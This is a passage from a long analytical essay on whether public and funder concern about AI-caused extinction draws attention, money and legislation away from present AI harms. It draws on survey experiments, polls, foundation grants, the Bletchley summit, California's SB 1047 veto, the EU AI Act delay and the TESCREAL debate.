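| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if all of them were false, three or four would probably pass that test by luck, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

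Six of the seven differences are positive, but only the first is clearly more than noise. It suggests that reading about extinction made people slightly *more* inclined to think AI could do immediate harm. Perhaps bad news about AI makes people think worse of AI in general.

The negative estimate is awkward for a paper whose title flatly denies any distraction. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did, with an adjusted P value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A critic could fairly say that the third version of the claim predicts this result, since a biased hiring tool may well seem less important to someone who has just read about human extinction.

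Hoes and Gilardi did not replicate the May result in June, when they asked the same question of a larger sample. The unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.18 to +0.40 for the June difference, so there may have been a small drop, but probably not one as large as May's. The experiments differed in that participants in June rated every statement about immediate harms, while those in May rated one picked at random. A plain average of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale.

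Participants also remained more worried about immediate harms. In June, every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than an existential catastrophe, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of both about the same, which is odd if they took extinction literally. But participants can't rate one outcome as thousands of times worse than another on a scale that stops at ten, so the impact ratings are not very sensitive to changes in what people consider serious.

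### What five headlines can't test

Hoes and Gilardi's participants read five headlines once, whereas critics worry about years of coverage. The control group had also heard talk of extinction, since by 2024 its members had lived through the publicity around the 2023 extinction statement, and the questionnaire asked them about existential risk. The experiments therefore measured the effect of a little more such talk on people who had already heard some. The participants had also signed up to an online panel, and although Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for ideology and gender, the samples weren't random for either country.

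Hoes describes the result more cautiously than the paper's title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says only that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less watchful about current ones, which leaves open the possibility that it sometimes does.

Another weakness of using ratings to test for distraction is that participants don't have to choose between dangers. They can give every danger a nine, even though nobody can read every article or join every campaign. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank dangers and offered them a petition for responsible AI, but their test of the distraction claim relies on the ratings.

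### Making people choose

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and had to pick the most and least compelling.

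Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, inequality and mental health ranked lower, and existential risk came last overall. The paper's abstract puts existential risk last "across all demographics", but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The team has a stake in the subject. Two members work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, and the others work for the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They take the danger of extinction seriously and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. Even so, they advise fellow campaigners to talk about jobs and children, hoping that rules adopted for those reasons, such as safety testing and independent audits, would also help to prevent a catastrophe. People who fear extinction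 would have little reason to give this advice if talk of extinction effectively drew the public away from everyday harms.

The test is weaker evidence than its ranking suggests. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of one can matter a lot, and a single unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. One of the six themes also has to rank last, even if people find them all compelling. And a message can get heavy newspaper coverage without persuading anyone to sign a petition.

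Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. They concede that search figures are volatile and a rough guide to what the public cares about. Still, reports of a present harm seem to have raised interest in regulation after two years of warnings about extinction had failed to.

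Most people who believe AI is likely to cause human extinction still don't treat it as an important political issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from around the start of June 2026. Of these, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely but didn't name AI as a top issue, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. People who give the risk so little priority are unlikely to neglect much else because of it. Every survey of present harms could also overstate how much people care, because people may say that deepfakes worry them but never vote or give money because of that worry.

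### After the alarm of September 2026

All of this evidence predates Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 and the weeks of publicity that followed. If extinction seemed too remote to compete with other worries before then, that may have changed.

Many Americans now say they take the danger seriously. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, held from 13 to 15 September, in which 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

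Quinnipiac also asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, which comes close to a before-and-after test. In March, 55% expected more harm, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, 53% did, a drop small enough to be sampling error. Worry about daily life therefore changed little while extinction was prominent in the news. But the polls had no control group, so other events between March and September could have raised the figure while the publicity lowered it.

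Other worries about AI have grown this year. Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October. The share who expect AI to have a negative effect on the environment over the next 20 years had risen sharply, as had the share who expect it to harm schools. Young adults accounted for much of the increase. Both questions are about the future, but they concern the kind of ordinary harm that critics say talk of extinction has drawn attention away from.

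YouGov polling found that fears about extinction and about AI's effects on society rose together in 2025. Compared with March, more Americans were worried about AI ending the human race, and slightly more were very concerned about particular effects of AI on society. However, fewer expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry. Talk of extinction is unlikely to explain that decline, because people usually judge their own industry by what they see at work.

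Political differences fit the same pattern. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI in general very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. These results don't fit the idea that fear of extinction displaces other concerns about AI, which should have left liberals relatively relaxed about the rest. But people who dislike one thing about AI tend to dislike others, and whatever raises one concern may raise them all, so a modest distraction effect would be hard to see in polls even if it exists.

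Quinnipiac's September poll made people choose which concerned them more, and 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said AI agents doing so on their own. This is evidence against the idea that rogue machines dominate public fears about AI. It gives less support to critics who want attention for present harms, because "humans using AI" covers a terrorist designing a virus as well as a man making deepfakes of a colleague.

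Most of these surveys are American. In a 37-country survey that Pew published in September 2026, more people expected AI to cause job losses than job growth (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Such worries are common elsewhere too, but one survey can't show whether talk of extinction has weakened them.

Americans don't seem to think their government has to choose between the dangers of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults in late September by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026)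 reports that most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm. Respondents could call all of these very important without ranking them, but a government that spends more on one may have less left for the others.

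## Has concern about extinction taken money and law away from present harms?

Unlike survey respondents, foundations and parliaments have to choose between dangers. Critics who say that talk of extinction diverts money and law rarely explain how. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from a Nature editorial, a blog post by Thorstad and press interviews with critics such as Gebru. In their version, talk of extinction has four effects:

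1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. Technology executives come to dominate the policy debate, where they argue for regulating themselves.
3. AI companies steer public discussion towards the future.
4. Politicians write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

If it has these effects, the argument concludes, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

### Testing the argument

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw effort away from present harms.

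Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains this growth more simply than concern about extinction does, since it attracted investors and also made more people worry about extinction. They add that some of the extra money could pay for work on present harms. They have no direct evidence of what motivated investors, but they find that the critics have none either.

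AI executives are prominent in the debate, though academics and politicians also signed the 2023 extinction statement. Swoboda and colleagues attribute the executives' influence to their existing power and money, and compare them with executives in the tobacco and energy industries. The comparison explains why people listen to AI executives, but not why some of those executives warn of extinction, because the tobacco and energy industries played down the dangers of their products.

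The evidence on how companies frame the debate is thin. In February 2024 Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. That July, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues infer that companies do worry about present harms, at least to their brands, and that OpenAI was trying to limit talk of every kind of harm. These are only two anecdotes, and Google's response to a public embarrassment reveals little about what it asks of legislators.

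Swoboda and colleagues also deny that attention is fixed, since a warning about extinction may lead people to look for other dangers too. They admit some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to remove prejudice from the training data, which might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

They conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported". That fairly describes the evidence critics have offered, but it doesn't rule out that some diversion happened. Much of the team's own evidence is anecdotal too, and one member, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

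### The record up to 2023

Some of their better evidence comes from Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the people who fear extinction. In 2023 he looked at what happened to present harms after the risk of extinction became a big news story that spring.

Google searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright all went up, while searches for lethal autonomous weapons went down. Interest in AI as a whole was also rising, so Grunewald used a statistical model to separate the effect of that general interest from the effect of interest in extinction. Most of the effects he found were too small to distinguish from zero. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, but with falls of 0.3 in searches for copyright and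 0.1 in searches for AI ethics. Grunewald acknowledges that the model leaves out other things that could have moved these searches, so his results are weak evidence both for the critics (the falls) and against them (the rise).

Groups working on present harms were still receiving grants. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the League $1.33 million over three years, more than double its 2021 grant, which covered five years. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so any effect of that spring's publicity might not have shown up yet.

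Grunewald came to think that the argument about distraction draws attention away from the disagreement over how large the risks are. Money spent on a negligible risk of extinction is wasted even if present harms would never have received it, while a substantial risk may justify moving some money towards it. Funding figures can show whether money moved, but they can't establish whether the move was justified.

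### How much money is there?

Loi and colleagues, writing for AlgorithmWatch, say that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation with roots in effective altruism, has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025. The number comes from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, but there it covers all the foundation's AI safety grants since 2017, including grants to people changing careers and to the research group Epoch AI. That total was about 12% of everything the foundation had given, and it averages less than $50 million a year. The post deliberately excludes spending on fairness, privacy and disinformation, so it can't show whether AI safety took money away from work on those problems.

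The figure is also out of date, and newer ones make the imbalance look much larger. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than the total Loi and colleagues cited for its whole history. The rough estimates for eleven funders in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting. Not all of that money is for preventing extinction. The 2026 estimate includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme also covers AI's impact on young people.

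There is no equally thorough count of spending on present harms, but the sums seem much smaller. In October 2025 ten American foundations launched Humanity AI, with $500 million to spend over five years on democracy, education, culture, labour and security (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). That averages $100 million a year, and some of it will go to work that isn't about harms, such as better uses of AI in schools. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the first awards from the coalition's shared fund, including $500,000 for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. By comparison, Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for a single new organisation doing alignment research.

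Other foundations also fund AI in the public interest, but that category is broader than work on AI's present harms. The Devex article *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025) reports that the foundation gave more than $75 million in grants that year. Recipients included groups using AI to advise small farmers and to forecast medical needs in disasters. This work is useful, but it doesn't address harms such as biased hiring software.

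### Did the money move?

AI safety has taken money from work on present harms only if that work receives less than it otherwise would. AI safety could receive many times more money than that work without having reduced its funding.

The available figures don't show a fall in funding for work on present harms. The Ford Foundation granted $710,144 to the Algorithmic Justice League in October 2025 (*Core support for the Algorithmic Justice League*) and, a month later, $1,015,000 to the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on workers, the climate and government (*General support and project support for institutional strengthening*). The annual income of the European AI & Society Fund, which pools foundation money for groups working on AI and rights, has grown from €1.5 million to €5.5 million since 2020. The $500 million for Humanity AI came more than two years after the extinction statement.

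American funding for work on bias did decline, but the timing does not support the claim that concern about extinction drew the money away. Much of that funding had followed the racial justice protests of 2020. The European AI & Society Fund's review *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?*, published in June 2023, drew on an interview with a manager at the MacArthur Foundation, who said the trend was already receding. By the time the review came out, extinction had been prominent in the news for only about three months.

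According to the same review, the war in Ukraine, the climate emergency and inflation have squeezed foundations' budgets. The review also found that the "media frenzy" about AI after ChatGPT was helping to win over new funders. That frenzy was about AI in general, so it doesn't prove that talk of extinction helped. But the review's findings do suggest that, in many foundations, work on AI bias competes for money more directly with work on refugees and the climate than with work on AI safety.

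Groups working on present harms would still be very vulnerable to a change in funders' priorities. Many of the groups the Fund supported said they would have to sharply cut back or stop their AI work without further grants, and they relied heavily on three foundations for core funding.

Coefficient Giving's money would probably not have gone to groups working on present harms. Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the foundation focuses on the highest-stakes risks and often finds proposed regulation of "smaller-scale harms" overly restrictive. Its spending on AI is more likely to compete with its other causes, such as global health and farm animal welfare. The foundation admits to "some zero-sum budget decisions" between them in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), though nearly all of its funds have larger budgets this year.

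Loi and colleagues suspect that inside AI companies, too, research on extinction can crowd out work on dangers such as chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions. They base this on reading job advertisements at Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2025, which can't show whom the companies would have hired if they had been less concerned about extinction.

Whom policymakers listen to may matter more than money, because a group can lose influence without losing any funding. The European AI & Society Fund complained that many policymakers would mistake the Future of Life Institute's position for the "civil society view", when the Fund's own grantees were working on fundamental rights and social justice.

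### Bletchley, Washington, Sacramento and Brussels

The critics' best example in politics is Britain's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, while the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness. Fear of extinction clearly shaped that agenda, but the organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were best placed to deal with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues similarly compare Bletchley to climate summits, which put global warming ahead of air pollution.

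That defence works better for some harms than for others. A British regulator can investigate a British employer's hiring software, but it can do little for someone in Kenya who labels violent images for an American company. Even so, fear of extinction was a large part of the reason for holding the summit, and without that fear there would probably have been no summit at all, rather than one about data workers.

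President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days before the Bletchley summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic dangers. Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights that year. Swoboda and colleagues count the order as evidence that concern about extinction has not distracted from present harms. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending its protections against both kinds of harm.

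Loi and colleagues describe a less visible influence: in 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who then became one of the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This gave people worried about extinction a way to influence lawmaking, but it doesn't show that the Senate dropped other work to address their concerns.

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes from the largest AI models, just after signing more than a dozen bills on what he called "specific, known risks". SB 1047 would have made developers submit safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to switch their models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom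 signs bills to combat deepfake election content* (2024) describes three of the bills he signed, and *Governor Newsom signs bills to crack down on sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024) describes three more, on sexual deepfakes and the watermarking of AI content.

Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that politicians can handle present harms while judging proposals about future ones on their merits. It is good evidence that a big fight over catastrophic risk didn't stop California from passing other AI laws, but not that present harms took priority over catastrophic risk, because Newsom rejected the bill for different reasons. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill singled out expensive models when small, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He agreed that the state couldn't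 wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and on the day of the veto he ordered agencies to expand their assessment of catastrophic risks (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024).

The Californian laws may also have dealt mainly with the easier problems. Newsom's list of current risks that legislators addressed that year includes deepfakes, privacy and workforce disruption, but not discrimination. Few voters will defend fake nude pictures, but rules on hiring software would impose costs on many employers.

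The European Union has since shown the same preference. A 2026 amendment to its AI Act banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images, from December 2026. But it postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including hiring software, until December 2027 and, for some products, August 2028. The delay leaves job applicants in Derek Mobley's position without those protections for longer.

Talk of extinction probably did not cause the delay. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards that companies needed were late and that it wanted to lighten the burden on business. Newsom also worried about holding back innovation when he vetoed the catastrophe bill. Concern for industry can weaken rules against either kind of harm, so people who want either set of rules can face the same opposition.

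### Present harms in the longtermist calculation

Loi and colleagues also object to longtermist reasoning itself, whether or not it has taken money or law away from present harms. They argue that it can't treat those harms as comparable to extinction, because it multiplies even a tiny chance of extinction by all the generations that might follow. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, lowering the chance of extinction by one in 10¹⁵ is worth a billion lives in expectation, more than any law against biased hiring software could save. Loi and colleagues say that near-term and long-term work could in theory support each other, but not while "one framework is designed to override the other".

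They are right about strong longtermism when the number of future lives is this large, but a much smaller number reverses the result. Thorstad's simple model, which assumes a 20% risk per century, implies only about 40 billion future lives. The same one-in-10¹⁵ reduction in risk is then worth 0.00004 of a life, and almost any useful law would do more good.

People don't have to be longtermists to put extinction ahead of present harms. Someone who cares only about people alive today may still do so if they think extinction is likely enough and preventable enough.

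A longtermist could reply that present harms count when they affect the future, as in Loi and colleagues' own example of human rights violations that erode democracy. But on this view, discrimination matters only as far as it endangers later generations. Someone wrongly rejected by hiring software has a legitimate complaint even if the rejection doesn't affect the survival of civilisation.

This is why Loi and colleagues want to start from rights, which can't simply be outweighed by benefits to other people. Greaves and MacAskill also accept near-absolute prohibitions on doing serious harm for the sake of the future. Such a prohibition would stop a longtermist from building a discriminatory system, but it wouldn't require them to spend anything on stopping someone else from building one. Starting from rights also doesn't settle how to divide a budget. A government that regards both discrimination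 and unlawful surveillance as rights violations still has to decide how many inspectors to assign to each.

Coefficient Giving still buys malaria treatments, although strict longtermist arithmetic would favor putting all its money into preventing extinction. But AI safety's share of its giving has grown from about 12% in the LessWrong count to roughly a third in 2025. The foundation explains the increase mainly by how fast AI is improving, a reason that someone who cared only about people alive today could share.

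The foundation's view of regulation is closer to what Loi and colleagues describe. Berger and Oehlsen write that it is "typically skeptical" of rules that would do little to reduce the worst risks. Those would usually include a law against biased hiring software, even an effective one. If a funder this large pressed that view on legislators, it could set back work on present harms without taking money from the groups that do it. The Californian and European cases contain no evidence that it did so.

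## Do the origins and backers of the worry count against it?

Some funders of AI safety also funded the first companies that set out to build very powerful AI. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres think the connection goes beyond money. In "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the journal First Monday in April 2024, they try to explain why people want to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any task a person can, and how this became "a dominant goal in AI", in the words of the page about the paper from Gebru's institute, DAIR. They trace the goal to a family of seven movements that they say descended from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children.

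Other critics care less about where the worry came from than about who profits from it today. Their argument could be right even if Gebru and Torres are wrong about the history.

### The seven movements

The acronym takes a letter from each movement. These are the dates in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online summary of the paper, except that the last row uses the year in which MacAskill introduced the word:

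| Movement | Central idea | Beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become more than human | Word from 1957, movement from the late 1980s |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon cause a break in history | Word from 1991 |
| Cosmism (the modern kind) | Posthumans should spread through space and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel's manifesto, 2010 |
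| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | The website LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation can show how to do the most good | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
| Longtermism | The long-term future is a key moral priority | Word from 2017 |

In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation with Gebru, Torres explains that the acronym began as shorthand because they kept having to list the same affiliations whenever they mentioned somebody. Nick Bostrom, for example, is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects a singularity, knows Goertzel well, shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism and helped found longtermism.

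*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the argument for treating the seven movements as one bundle. The argument is that they share ancestors and members, that they expect either paradise or apocalypse, that discriminatory attitudes are common in them, and that very rich people support them.

### The eugenics charge

The link to eugenics is through transhumanism. The biologist Julian Huxley named the movement in a 1957 essay, where he wrote that the human species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". Two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. Eugenicists of his generation wanted people with desirable traits to have more children and others to have fewer, and California forcibly sterilised people on such grounds from 1909 to 1979. Torres describes transhumanism as the next step, from breeding the best possible humans to creating something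 beyond them. Genetic engineering later offered a way to do this within one generation and by individual choice, which is why people call the newer version "liberal" eugenics.

Gebru and Torres argue that the old attitudes survived too. One piece of evidence is a message from the 1990s in which Bostrom made a racist claim about the intelligence of Black people and used a slur. Bostrom has apologised and repudiated the message, but Torres objects in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that he never withdrew the claim about intelligence. Carla Zoe Cremer, a former effective altruist, has described a scoring system that the movement's leaders tested on its members, which deducted points for an IQ below 120.

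Torres also quotes Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which lists as one such risk the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children until humanity becomes "less brainy but more fertile". The quotation is accurate but omits Bostrom's later points that IQ scores have been rising and that natural selection works too slowly for the difference in birth rates to matter.

All this is a good reason to ask how such people would treat anyone they considered less intelligent, and it bears directly on whether a posthuman future is desirable. It has much less to do with whether a superintelligence would seize power, because the argument that it would includes no claims about heredity. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the idea of correlation to statistics. Ronald Fisher, another eugenicist, popularised the 0.05 threshold for P values. Researchers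 who measure racial bias in software use both, and nobody thinks their results are wrong because of who introduced or popularised these tools.

The history of an idea can still show where to look for a weak assumption. IQ testing encouraged people to think of intelligence as a single quantity by which everyone can be ranked, and Steven Pinker argues that AI doomsday scenarios contain the same mistake. But the history can't show that the scenarios depend on that assumption.

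### The money, and the language of safety

The financial ties are easy to document. According to Globaia, Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to the institute that became MIRI, and he, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn were early backers of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion when they started OpenAI, which later received $30 million from Open Philanthropy. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who is now in prison for fraud.

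People in these movements did help the companies get started. Whether they drive the companies now is less clear, since Microsoft's reported investment in OpenAI had reached $10 billion by 2023, more than 300 times Open Philanthropy's grant. Torres agrees that Microsoft and Google want profits, but considers the ideology just as important. To show that, Torres would have to argue that without the ideology these companies would have built something else, or built the same technology much later.

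Tracing money can also produce odd groupings. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant to the Center for AI Safety under Musk's company xAI because the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, advises xAI. Hendrycks is a critic of longtermism.

Gebru and Torres conclude that the language of safety helps companies evade accountability. They argue that a company can sell unsafe products and gather power while saying it is guarding humanity's future. They add that describing a chatbot as if it were a person also helps companies, because the blame then falls on the machine. They point to Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters for as little as $1.32 an hour.

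That is a serious charge against OpenAI, but it doesn't show that warnings about extinction protected the company from having to answer for it. Better evidence would be a regulator who dropped a case, or a customer who overlooked a defect, because the company seemed to be saving the world. O'Sullivan's essay, discussed below, suggests a subtler effect, in which a safety team's papers on extinction make routine regulation look trivial. This is plausible but would be hard to measure.

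Another of Gebru and Torres's arguments doesn't depend on the worry's intellectual origins. Engineers test a product against the job it is supposed to do. A system that is supposed to do everything has no defined job, so nobody can write a complete set of tests for it. In 2022 Meta advertised a model called Galactica as able to summarise academic papers, solve mathematical problems and more, but withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users were getting authoritative-sounding nonsense. Gebru and Torres infer that developers should build systems with narrow, well-defined purposes. MIRI, which they place inside the bundle, makes the related complaint that developers can't reliably give a superintelligence the goals they intend.

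### A bundle of opponents

Torres counts as a "TESCREAList" anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements. This definition is broad enough to include both a longtermist effective altruist and a cosmist from the Extropy Institute, who have no movement in common. Anders Sandberg admits that he probably fits all seven, but Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist.

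James Hughes and Eli Sennesh call the idea a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles. Hughes runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which favours a progressive version of transhumanism, so this is not a defence of Silicon Valley from the right. The two were still disputing the acronym in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025), a podcast that also discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism". They are right that a transhumanist can be a socialist, but "conspiracy theory" is a poor description of an argument that relies largely on published manifestos and reported investments.

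Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* criticizes Gebru and Torres but gives them more credit. It appeared in Asterisk, which has ties to effective altruism and so is not neutral. Brennan compares the bundle to liberal democracy. Republicans and Democrats seem to agree about very little, but a medieval peasant would notice that both believe in elections and free speech. Similarly, Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths, yet both assume that human minds aren't special and that our descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan objects that Torres treats the assumptions behind a debate as the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist, for example, can fear AI without wanting to become posthuman.

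Torres answers that the "doomers" and the "accelerationists" want the same future and differ mainly over how likely AI is to kill everyone first. The philosopher Seth Lazar has also objected that the concept is highly polemical and ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder".

The first answer fairly describes Yudkowsky and Andreessen. But they disagree about the probability that AI will kill everyone, which is the question in dispute, so Yudkowsky demands a halt and Andreessen opposes any delay. A word that covers both men helps a historian of ideas but is of little use to a legislator. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, and so is closer to Yudkowsky on that question than Andreessen is.

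Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, came to the worry from outside longtermism. Torres remembers that longtermists once struggled to interest them, but both now warn of extinction. Gebru, who knew Bengio, says in Truthdig's conversation that he "was not in that bundle". She connects his change of mind with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Hinton's with a former student who cofounded OpenAI. She also wonders whether scientists want to feel important.

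Some of the worry's origins and backers may count against it. But if critics can explain away anyone who becomes convinced after contact with a member of the longtermist movement, no outsider's agreement can ever count. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the danger, so his warnings are unlikely to be a way of advertising Google's products.

The origins of the critics' views can be questioned too. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the rhetoric of Gebru and Torres to twentieth-century arguments about determinism and Christian beliefs about the millennium. In an interview with Sirius, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres recalled critiquing transhumanism in one of Torres's first published papers. Dismissing the later work as a return to an old dislike would not answer any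 of its arguments.

### Who gains from the warning?

O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema magazine, that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are those building it. In his account, the warnings make a handful of executives look indispensable, and a company that may be building humanity's last invention can ask investors to ignore its losses. He says fear also makes public debate seem like a luxury. Human-level AI is usually forecast to be five to 20 years away, which he describes as near enough to justify huge investments and far enough off to postpone accountability.

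He adds that since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. That is true, but it is now a weaker reason for doubt because most forecasters have underestimated recent progress.

O'Sullivan's best example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving. O'Sullivan concludes that it was never about saving humanity. The episode does show that a commercial partner could defeat a board whose job was to restrain the company. But someone who fears extinction could cite the same episode as a reason not to let AI companies supervise themselves.

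*Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026), written as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, focuses more on effective altruism (EA) than on the company. Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects the sale to bring the movement billions of dollars. MacAskill encouraged Bankman-Fried to earn a fortune and give it away, and Torres accuses effective altruists of promoting a story about Bankman-Fried's modest life while he had a $35 million penthouse. Torres also mentions the $18.5 million that the movement's umbrella organisation spent on an estate in Oxfordshire.

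Luxury and bad judgement about a donor are not evidence of what a superintelligence would do. The shares matter more, because people who own part of Anthropic, or hope for grants from those who do, will find it awkward to conclude that Anthropic should stop. This conflict of interest gives them a reason to play down the danger, or at least to believe that careful companies can manage it, so readers should be more suspicious of their reassurances than of their warnings.

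Gebru argues that the ideology suits billionaire donors because it gives them the role of saving humanity with their money and intellect, without making them think about the people they exploit. This is a convincing explanation of why rich people like the idea, but it can't explain why people with no wealth to justify are also worried.

### Regulatory capture

Critics disagree about what the companies want from governments. O'Sullivan thinks the executives' chosen role calls for "minimal regulation", while Gebru accuses them of seeking rules that suit them. Different companies may want different things. But if opposing a law and supporting it both count as proof of selfishness, the accusation can't be tested.

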